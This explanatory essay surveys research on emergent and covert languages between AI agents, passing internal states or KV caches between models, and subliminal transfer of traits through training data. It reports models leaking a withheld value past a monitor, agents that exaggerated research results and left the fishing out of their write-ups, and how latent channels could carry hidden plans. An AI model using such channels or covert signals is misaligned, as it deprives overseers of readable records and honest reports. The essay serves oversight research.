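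SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts that the researchers changed the training to keep the messages humanlike, because they wanted agents that could negotiate in readable language. News stories that summer wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm, and Dhruv Batra, a visiting researcher at Facebook, spent considerable effort correcting the story. The messages weren't secret, because the researchers had all of them.

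The strange messages may still have worked. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) quoted a spokesperson as saying that such conversations sometimes ended in successful deals, while some versions of the bots negotiated badly in readable English. But a deal doesn't prove that the repeated words meant anything, because the agents might have reached the same deal if someone had scrambled those words.

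### Does the receiver respond?

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished positive signalling from positive listening, which researchers had often conflated. Positive signalling means that the sender's messages depend on what it sees or intends to do. Positive listening means that the receiver behaves differently because of the message. In the urn game, the sender's urns could become lopsided while the receiver's stayed even. An observer would then find a strong link between states and signals, even though the signals would not affect what the receiver did.

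Lowe and colleagues found this pattern in trained agents. In simple games where each agent sent a message and then acted, the messages predicted the sender's next action but had little or no effect on what the other agent did. One likely reason is that a single network produced both the message and the action, so the two shared information whether or not the other agent used the message.

They recommended testing for listening directly, by changing only the message and measuring how much the receiver's choice of action changes. This test is more demanding than looking for odd messages or statistical patterns in a transcript, and it applies to claims about language models as well. Strange text between two agents could be a code, or it could be noise that neither of them uses.

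### Language models that move away from English

Language models already have a language, so researchers who study them ask how far they will move away from it. Quadir's *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* describes an experiment on shared conventions by researchers in London and Copenhagen. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list and scored if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a common name. The groups also had tipping points, at which a small number of agents that kept choosing a different name could get everyone else to switch to it.

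*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which an alien called a Veyru has fallen ill on Earth. As Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) explains, a stranger can see the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine, and a doctor knows the medicine but has to rely on the stranger's description. The longer they take to communicate, the worse the patient gets. The agents play repeatedly, so they benefit from finding shorter ways of saying things.

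*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes agents that began in English and ended with languages that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call incomprehensible to humans. In one example, a full English sentence shrank over several rounds to "@D8fB", which the other agent still understood and acted on. No one had told the agents to use a code, and they had no one to hide their messages from. The languages were compositional, so agents could build new words from existing parts.

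A new language emerged only when three conditions all held: the agents were under pressure to be brief, they ran on strong models, and they had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could agree on conventions. In the urn game, by contrast, the players never discuss their code. The postmortems could also help overseers, because a readable record of them would explain part of the language.

Passing the language on was easier than creating it. Newcomers learned it just by taking part in conversations, and weaker models that could not have invented a language could still learn an existing one. If an overseer replaces some of the agents, the replacements may therefore soon use the same language. An overseer who starts keeping records only after the early discussions will have no record of the agents defining their terms.

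The American company Emergence saw a milder change in a less controlled setting. It placed 80 agents in eight simulated towns for 16 days, with jobs, money and reputations. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mix. SmarterArticles reports that in the first days, human reviewers could not follow the Gemini agents' messages about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for OpenAI's agents, over 40% for Claude's and 20% for DeepSeek's. Messages from the Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable.

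Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) shows that headlines have changed little since 2017. SmarterArticles argues that the agents were compressing their messages rather than encrypting them, and its examples support this. In the mixed town, "cold read" meant a check by someone with no stake in the result, and agents used the phrase 1,472 times. A Claude agent described a document that had passed three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands", which is baffling at first, but a reader who knows "cold read" can work it out. Many professions have jargon that is just as hard for outsiders. Emergence had not released its full transcripts by late September 2026, so other researchers couldn't yet test how much a short glossary would help.

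### How much can outsiders understand?

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, measured this directly. They used four models that read text and images, all old by the standards of late 2026. A sender described one of ten pictures, and a receiver had to identify it, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The sender used plain English, an "efficient" language it had invented to save words, or a "covert" language it had invented to be clear to the receiver but not to an observer.

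A tight length limit led some models to coin words even in plain English. When GPT-4o had to describe a flag in a single word, it used a word not found in dictionaries 46% of the time, but it hardly ever did so with two or more words. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to understand. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an efficient language, receivers who knew that language identified 89% of flags from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% from plain English descriptions of similar length.

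Carmeli and colleagues then gave GPT-4o's descriptions of invented flags to other models and to 15 people. None of them had seen the sender's vocabulary.

| Receiver | Plain English | Efficient language | Covert language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |
| Average of the four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |

The efficient descriptions were single words, while the others could have up to five, so part of the drop in the middle column comes from shorter messages. People could still partly understand the covert language, choosing the right flag three times as often as they would have by guessing. Carmeli and colleagues told the models to hide their meaning, so the result doesn't show whether the models would try to do so on their own.

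The experiment also provides some evidence for focal points. In one condition, the receiver never saw the sender's covert vocabulary but made up its own for the same pictures. With GPT-4o as the sender, a GPT-4o receiver identified 71% of flags, a Qwen receiver 43%, and a receiver running on Pixtral, a smaller model, 22%. The two copies of GPT-4o had apparently made similar choices independently. Pixtral also did well when paired with copies of itself, but that result is hard to interpret because it had scored near chance in plain English.

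This similarity could also help overseers. When GPT-4o acted as an observer that didn't know a covert language was in use, it identified 53% of the flags its copy described, about twice Qwen's 27%. A copy of the sender may be the best available reader of its private language, but according to the previous section's argument about near-copies, it also has the most reason to join a plot.

Human participation may keep such languages closer to those people develop. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people, pairs of language models, and mixed pairs develop artificial vocabularies in a similar game. All three kinds of pair learned to communicate reliably. The model pairs' vocabularies differed subtly from those of the human pairs, and the mixed pairs' vocabularies were more like the human ones.

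Agents can also develop signals inside messages that look ordinary. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) told models to withhold a confidential value and had a monitor screen each message. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra still reliably came to convey the value to a partner. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did not, and Claude Opus 5 did so in three of ten games.

Developers may also give up readability on purpose, because long messages take time and money. The method in *When LLMs Develop Languages* has several models invent compact notations for their reasoning, tests the notations, and keeps those that lead to correct answers with less text, whether or not people can read them. To save more, some researchers have models exchange internal states instead of words.

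## Can people follow systems that exchange internal states instead of words?

An agent that sends a message in English has to write it one piece at a time, and the receiving agent has to read all of it before starting work. The message also leaves out most of what the sender computed. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods for passing internal states directly, gives these as the main reasons for skipping the words. Engineers design such methods to make teams of agents faster and better, not to hide anything, but the resulting messages are long lists of numbers that no overseer can read unaided.

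### Embeddings, hidden states and caches

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the token on its own. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it using the tokens that came before. Each updated list is called a hidden state. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but its later hidden states depend on whether the text is about a river or a loan.

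To draw on earlier tokens, each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. The key works like a label on a folder and the value like the contents. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and takes most from the values whose keys match best. Earlier keys and values don't change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

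A model uses its last hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. Suppose it gives "Tuesday" a probability of 55% and "Thursday" 45%, and writes "Tuesday". The reader doesn't learn how close the choice was unless the model adds more tokens to say so. An early method called CIPHER preserves this information by sending an average of the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

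Other methods send hidden states. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, paused one model partway through its layers and combined its hidden state with another model's. They reported results up to 27% better than with text messages, using less than a quarter of the computation. The method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) inserts a series of the sender's last hidden states into the receiver's input, where the embeddings of a written message would normally go.

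### A handoff between two copies of a model

Many newer methods pass the KV cache. One of the best known is LatentMAS, which *HyLaT* (2026) describes briefly. Suppose agent A has to study a long bug report, and agent B, a copy of the same model, has to write the repair. The handoff goes like this:

1. A reads the report, and every layer stores a key and a value for each token.
2. A works on the problem without writing words. It feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, in place of the embedding of a chosen token, and repeats this several times. Each step adds to the cache.
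3. The software running the agents copies A's cache into B's memory.
4. B reads its own instructions. Its attention covers A's keys and values as well as its own, so it carries on much as if it had read the report and done A's thinking itself.
5. B writes the repair as ordinary text.

The two agents have the same weights, so B can use a key that A computes without the two having to develop a code first.

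### Translation between different models

Different models lack this shared code, even when their caches have the same shape. In *Think Before You Speak*, Khare (2026) took two models from the Qwen3 family whose caches have identical dimensions and made the smaller one answer from the larger one's cache. The smaller model scored about 25% on three tests with mostly four-option questions, which is what guessing would achieve. But in a larger pair from the same family, Qwen3-4B answered 83% of science questions correctly from the 8B model's cache, compared with 87% from its own.

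Replacing a model's internal states with close matches can fail. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, had a sender read a passage while the receiver read the same passage with the answer blanked out. They replaced the receiver's keys with the most similar ones from a bank of 6,000 that it had produced on other texts. The receiver got none of the answers right, compared with 18% without help. Attention depends on which keys match best, so a small error can send it to the wrong tokens. After a little training, a receiver that kept its own cache and used the sender's alongside it did as well as if it had read the full passage.

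Engineers can also train a translator. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, built one that works in four steps:

1. It removes the sender's position marks. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text, and different models may do this differently.
2. It pairs layers at the same relative depth. If the sender has 28 layers and the receiver has 36, the receiver's layer 18 gets its input from the sender's layer 14.
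3. It passes the keys and values through small neural networks, which convert them into the receiver's format. A learned weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each group counts.
4. It adds the receiver's own position marks.

Chen and colleagues first had both models read the same text and adjusted the translator until its output resembled the receiver's own cache. They then trained it further on maths and science questions, rewarding translations that led the receiver to correct answers. Across six pairings of Qwen3 models, the translated caches beat text on all three kinds of question used in training when both models could see the question. Training on those kinds of question may account for part of the translator's lead.

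Translation also worked from a Mistral model to a Qwen model. Deng and colleagues tried a simpler fixed conversion from a GPT-Neo model to a Qwen model, and every attempt failed. Two unrelated models can therefore share internal states, but somebody has to build and train the link between them.

### How much does a cache hold?

The difference in size between a token and its cache entry is enormous. Seventeen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 131,072 possibilities, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). Now take a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values. If each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, the cache for one token occupies

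32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 16 = 1,048,576 bits,

where the 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 63,000 times as much as the token itself. The example is realistic: Qwen3-8B has the same dimensions but 36 layers.

Storage size is a poor measure of how much new information the receiver gets, though. The model computes the cache from its input, so a copy of the model given the same input would produce the same cache, apart from rounding. A report of 1,000 tokens takes up roughly two kilobytes and its cache about 131 megabytes, but anyone who has the model and the report can recreate the whole cache. If B already has the report, A's cache gives it no new facts and only saves it some computation.

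B can learn a great deal from the cache when it hasn't seen A's input. Suppose A reads a confidential file and then writes a ten-token summary. The ten tokens carry at most 166 bits, but their keys and values also depend on the file, because each layer drew on everything that came before. If the software passes on those cache entries, B may learn things that the summary omits, and a person who reads only the summary can't tell how much. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly warns that internal states may contain sensitive information even though people can't read them.

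How much of a cache the receiver needs also depends on what other information it has. Chen and colleagues divided a cache into 288 groups, one for each head in each layer, and blanked out some of them. With only ten groups left intact, a receiver that also had the question scored 88.3% on school maths problems, down from 91.7%. A receiver that had only the cache scored poorly even with 150 groups intact.

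Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, tested whether models lose anything that matters by communicating in text. Wenzel used a tool that breaks an internal state into simpler features, and found that 88% of them disappeared when one model wrote a message and another read it. Yet on tasks about concepts in different languages, agents that exchanged internal states did only as well as those that used text. The lost features mostly concerned the form of the words rather than their meaning. Wenzel had expected the opposite, and suggests that harder tasks might still reveal an advantage to exchanging internal states.

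### Do the receivers use the messages?

The clearest gain is in speed. When Qwen3-8B sent to Qwen3-4B, Khare's method produced the first token of the answer in 0.12 seconds, compared with 1.47 seconds when the larger model first wrote a hint. That is 12.2 times faster, but the full answer was only 1.5 times faster, taking 2.6 seconds instead of 3.9. Accuracy was also slightly higher than with text. When the smaller model sent to the larger one, text was more accurate on all four tests.

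A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the message. Many of these systems include a trained component between the models, and that component may help the receiver whatever the sender transmits. To check whether the message matters, researchers give the receiver a message about an unrelated question and see whether its score drops. Lowe and colleagues recommended this test for earlier agents.

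Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, ran the swap on LatentMAS and on Cache-to-Cache, a widely cited method that translates one model's cache and merges it into another's. They also tested their own method, in which the sender drafts an answer and passes on the draft's cache. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar check on LatentMAS with maths problems. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* adds a result for models that repeatedly revise a whole passage instead of writing it token by token.

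| Method and test | Gain over no message (percentage points) | Loss after swapping in an unrelated message |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, science questions | 15.4 | 0.4 |
| LatentMAS, science questions | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| LatentMAS, competition maths | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| LatentMAS, school maths | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| Draft-KV, general knowledge | 40.6 | 41.6 |
| Diffusion models | 64.3 | 63.6 |

Cache-to-Cache kept almost all of its gain after the swap, so the receiver was hardly using what the sender had computed. Better senders didn't help much either. When Wu and colleagues tried senders whose own scores differed by nearly 30 points, the receiver's score rose by only 3.5 points.

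The school maths result shows that communication can also go unnoticed when accuracy is the only measure. Messages seemed to make almost no difference because two effects nearly cancelled out. Having any message at all lowered the receiver's accuracy by 6.2 points, but having the right one restored 5.2 of those points. With a larger model, both effects appeared to reverse, though Zhang and Emu used only 60 to 100 problems for these comparisons.

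The experiments in the last two rows leave little doubt that internal states can carry content. In the Draft-KV test, a small receiving model scored 37% alone, 78% with the right message from a much larger model and 36% with a wrong one. In both experiments, researchers had trained the link to carry useful content. The diffusion models' link was specific to its task, and early attempts to reuse it on different tasks brought no detectable benefit. None of these experiments shows agents inventing a private language in their internal states.

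### Does any deployed system work this way?

Deployed AI systems apparently do not exchange internal states yet. Deng and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that agents in every deployed multi-agent system exchange information as text, and *Latent Cache Flow* describes current agents in the same way. A company could be using an internal channel without having announced it, but there are practical reasons for the delay. The software needs access to the internals of both models, which rules out most combinations of models from rival companies. Translating between models also adds to the cost, since ten different models would need 90 translators if each needed a separate one for every other model. *Latent Cache Flow* reduces the size of a translator to about 4% of the earlier version, which would make such a network cheaper but no easier for people to read.

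Deployed systems do reuse caches within a single model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks conversations for misuse. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The conversation is already in Claude's KV cache, so Claude doesn't have to read it again, and it gives its assessment in words. Liu distinguishes this kind of reuse from messages between agents because its purpose is to avoid repeating a computation.

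### What can people read?

An overseer can record every number in a cache without knowing what the numbers mean. Researchers are developing tools that turn internal states into words, mainly to find out what a single model is thinking. The Jacobian lens, for example, picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary tests in which an improved version more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

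Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions of a model's hidden states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and describes it in text. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

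This is a version of Lewis's signalling game with the same weakness. The reward depends on reconstruction, so the two copies could in principle settle on a code that works for them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't directly reward readable or faithful descriptions. In practice, the descriptions were readable and became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

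*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team now prioritises translating models' internal activity into text. The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely, but that proved difficult, and translation is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for some of its monitors on deployed models, though in December 2026 the team said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing even where agents still write to each other in English, because models are doing more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

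Reading a handoff between agents would be harder than reading one hidden state. In the example model above, a report of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 hidden states, and the cache contains keys and values computed from them, not the states themselves. An overseer would have to choose which parts to translate and might miss the important one. However, overseers may not need a new translator for every model. In a small experiment, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* converted 45 features of a Qwen model into the format of a Gemma model, and Gemma's translator described them much as Qwen's own did.

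The receiving model could also report in words what it received, much as Claude assesses its own conversations. This would take few resources, but a receiver colluding with the sender would have a reason to leave something out.

### An open channel with unreadable contents

The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* warns that LatentMAS could let one agent pass a plan against human interests to the next without either putting it into words. Agents could already pass on such a plan in text by using a private shorthand or writing plainly where nobody looks, although the post claims that steganography used to be the only way. Unlike a cache, though, text leaves a record that people can read and check later.

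Engineers have to build the channel, so they know which models it connects and when it carries something. Even if overseers can't read the contents, they have several options. They can close the channel and require text, or swap the messages to find out whether the receiver depends on them. If they have kept the sender's input, they can check that nobody has altered the cache by recomputing it on a trusted copy of the model. They can also train activation probes to look for signs of collusion in the receiver's internal state.

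People can know that the channel exists without knowing what a particular message is for. Two caches may look equally meaningless to a person, even if one contains only a bug report and the other also contains a plan to approve faulty work. Recomputing the caches wouldn't reveal the difference either, because a plan that the sender formed while reading would also appear in the trusted copy.

Liu says the field has settled on a compromise in which systems use words for final answers and anything else people need to check, and internal states for the steps in between. In a team of agents that review one another's code, any attempt by one reviewer to persuade another to let a fault through would happen in those intermediate steps. *HyLaT* keeps part of the agents' exchange in text that overseers can read, but they would still need to check that the text matches the part they can't read.

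Agents that can only write text can't start exchanging internal states on their own, because that requires software that copies memory from one model to another. But agents that help build their successors may be writing that software.

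## Can a model pass traits to its successors through training data?

AI agents already do much of the work of building new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of this rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, rather than from better agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

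The Rundown AI also reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure. METR, an independent evaluator, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people tried to make a training script run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

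Agents do much worse when they also have to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it.

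Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's working notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. A developer therefore can't rely on an agent's own account of what it contributed to the next model.

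### Training data written by other models

An agent can influence its successor by supplying training data, even if it doesn't invent a new training method. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They use this method, called distillation, to make smaller models, pass on particular skills, and produce examples that people would take too long to write. The student can learn from text the teacher wrote or from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information because they also show how likely the alternatives were.

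A model can influence training data without writing any of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing examples by how well they agree with a biased teacher, then trains the student on the examples selected. The agents that clean the data in the first section's development team have roughly this power.

Developers can check training data before they use it. If a teacher model wrote that reviewers should approve each other's faulty work, a person or a program could find and delete that example. But a trait may survive this kind of check through subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's trait from that model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

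### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their best-known experiment used a teacher that loved owls. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which most later studies follow closely:

1. The researchers give a language model a trait, usually through a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before anything else. An example is "You love cats."
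2. They ask this teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. This student never sees the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

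After training, the student often names the teacher's animal much more than it did before. In one version of the experiment, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained students on 100,000 lists from a cat-loving teacher (*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 2026). The students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in models with public weights. The effect also occurred when they gave the teacher its trait by fine-tuning instead of prompting, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

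Several controls narrow down the explanation. Students trained on number lists from a teacher without the trait don't acquire it, so training on numbers isn't enough by itself. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggests that the numbers contain no general code for "owl" that would work on any model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each reply, so the order of the numbers mattered.

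### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the student starts with weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + d, where d is a small change. Let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ produces on the training prompts. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, measured at θ₀.

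1. For a small d, the teacher's outputs differ from those of the starting model by approximately Jd.
2. The student's training reduces the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, ½|f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)|².
3. At the start, the slope of this error with respect to the weights is approximately −JᵀJd. Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and it converts gaps in the outputs into directions for the weights.
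4. Training moves the weights against the slope by a small positive step size η, so the student's change is approximately ηJᵀJd.
5. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is d · ηJᵀJd = η|Jd|².

Because |Jd|² is a squared length, it can't be negative, so imitation moves the student in the teacher's direction or, if the teacher's change didn't affect these outputs, leaves it where it was. This holds whatever the prompts are about. Filtering the data removes rows of J, which can make |Jd|² smaller but not negative.

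If the teacher got its trait from one small training step aimed at that trait, then d points in a direction that strengthens the trait, and the student's step strengthens it too. If the teacher took many steps, d combines many changes. The student still moves towards the combination, but an individual trait within it can weaken.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case of this in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. A small network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has some extra outputs that are not trained. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student recognises digits with accuracy well above chance, even though its training included no digits or labels. Li and colleagues also explain why having more extra outputs helps. With only a few, most of the change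 in the teacher's weights does not affect those outputs, so the student cannot learn it from them.

### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, a and b, can show why the argument needs the shared starting point. Suppose its output on a number prompt is a + b²/2 and its preference for owls is b. When b is 1, increasing either weight increases the number output at a rate of 1, so J is (1, 1).

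The teacher starts at a = 0 and b = 1, with a number output of 0.5. Training it to like owls a little more raises b to 1.1 and, as a side effect, raises its number output to 0.605. A student with the teacher's original weights then takes one training step, with η = 0.5, to imitate that number. The student's output is 0.105 below the teacher's, so each of its weights rises by 0.0525. The formula predicts 0.05 because it is exact only when d is infinitely small.

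Suppose another student starts at a = 0 and b = −1. Its number output is also 0.5, because squaring b removes the minus sign. But increasing b lowers this student's number output, so J is (1, −1), and training reduces b.

| | Liking for owls before | Liking for owls after | Number output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1.1 | 0.605 |
| Student with the same start | 1 | 1.0525 | 0.606 |
| Student with a different start | −1 | −1.0525 | 0.606 |

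Both students match the teacher's numbers equally well, but one moves towards liking owls and the other moves further away. In general, if a student starts with different parameters from the teacher, its J also differs and its outputs may too, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative. The trait may still transfer, but the calculation no longer guarantees it.

### Is it an artefact of one training method?

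The calculation covers a single step with an idealised method, and experiments in 2026 gave conflicting results on how much the effect depends on the details of training. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with less computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker above and below the best rank, and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

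In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred an animal preference to Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, while training all of its weights with plain gradient descent, the method in the calculation above. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the transfer, although the training method can still determine whether the effect appears in a particular model. Longer training could strengthen the transfer, but it made the student worse at modelling ordinary language.

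Nief and colleagues also found that a trait can appear much less often when the system prompt used in training is removed, and this finding doesn't depend on whether LoRA is the cause. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At the best LoRA rank, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same system prompt but only 12.9% without one, compared with 8.9% before training. A developer who tests a successor under different instructions from those used in training could miss most of an acquired trait.

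### Steering vectors

The calculation assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher that gets its trait only from a system prompt has the same weights as its student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this case. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt telling the teacher to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that a student trained on numbers the teacher generated learns a similar vector.

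To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and the trait almost completely stopped transferring. When they replaced the teacher's instruction with the vector, the trait still transferred. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the behaviour it had acquired.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how strongly a steering vector could make the original model prefer that animal. Four of the vectors, including those for rabbits and frogs, had no effect, and students didn't acquire a preference for those animals either.

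Blank and colleagues use the same account to explain why the effect should fail between model families. Models from different families represent "owl" differently, so an owl vector changes their choice of numbers differently. To check this, they steered an OLMo model with its own vectors and measured how well it predicted numbers from a similarly biased Qwen model. The steering made its predictions worse. This result supports the explanation, but they didn't train a student from one family on data from the other in this test.

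### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues trained students on data from different models, using families of small models whose developers had varied one factor at a time, such as each model's random starting weights or the order of its training text. They trained many students with different settings and counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. The last column of the table gives the typical gain among only the students that exceeded every control.

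| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same random start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different random start and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different random start and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

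Transfer between different models was usually weak, but it happened far more often than chance would explain. The largest gain between Pythia models that had different random starts and saw their training text in different orders was 61.1 points. So the failure to pass a love of owls from GPT-4.1 to Qwen doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated models. Such transfer may happen because models trained on similar text develop some similar links between numbers and animals, much as they may share focal points.

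The signal was also simpler in some of these models than the shuffling test had suggested. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher did. These lists preserved 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. Nobody would notice the trait by reading the lists, but where number frequencies carry much of the signal, a program could detect that something had changed by comparing those frequencies with an unbiased model's.

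A text filter can also fail when a student learns from the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher may rank animal words among its likely next words even when the text contains no animals. A developer who inspects only the text would not see these rankings. Tang and colleagues found that words related to the teacher's favoured animal appeared among its ten most likely choices more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. Removing animal names from what the student learned sharply reduced transfer but did not eliminate it.

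The transfer to expect in real self-improvement therefore depends on how developers build the next model. Fine-tuning it from the same base as the model that wrote its data resembles the strongest cases in the table, while training a new base model from scratch resembles the weaker ones.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for owls would do little to help AI systems carry out a joint plan. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complex traits could transfer between copies of the same model.

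One test used a skill that the student almost entirely lacked. The teacher learned to predict the output of a small, randomly generated neural network that turned four numbers into four others. It then wrote ordinary text, with all digits and words related to the task removed. A student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for that text. Its predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 92% for the teacher's predictions and 27% for a simple linear formula. Before training, the student had almost never answered in the right format. Another student, trained on the text alone, learned the format but not the skill.

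Training on text alone strengthened a skill the student model already had. A teacher model became good at counting letters and then answered unrelated questions. Students trained on its answers improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% on letter counting, while those trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%.

The steering-vector account is incomplete, because the student evidently learned something more general than a single vector applied at one layer could reproduce. On the number task, the best steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find did about as well as the student on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the vector explained 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

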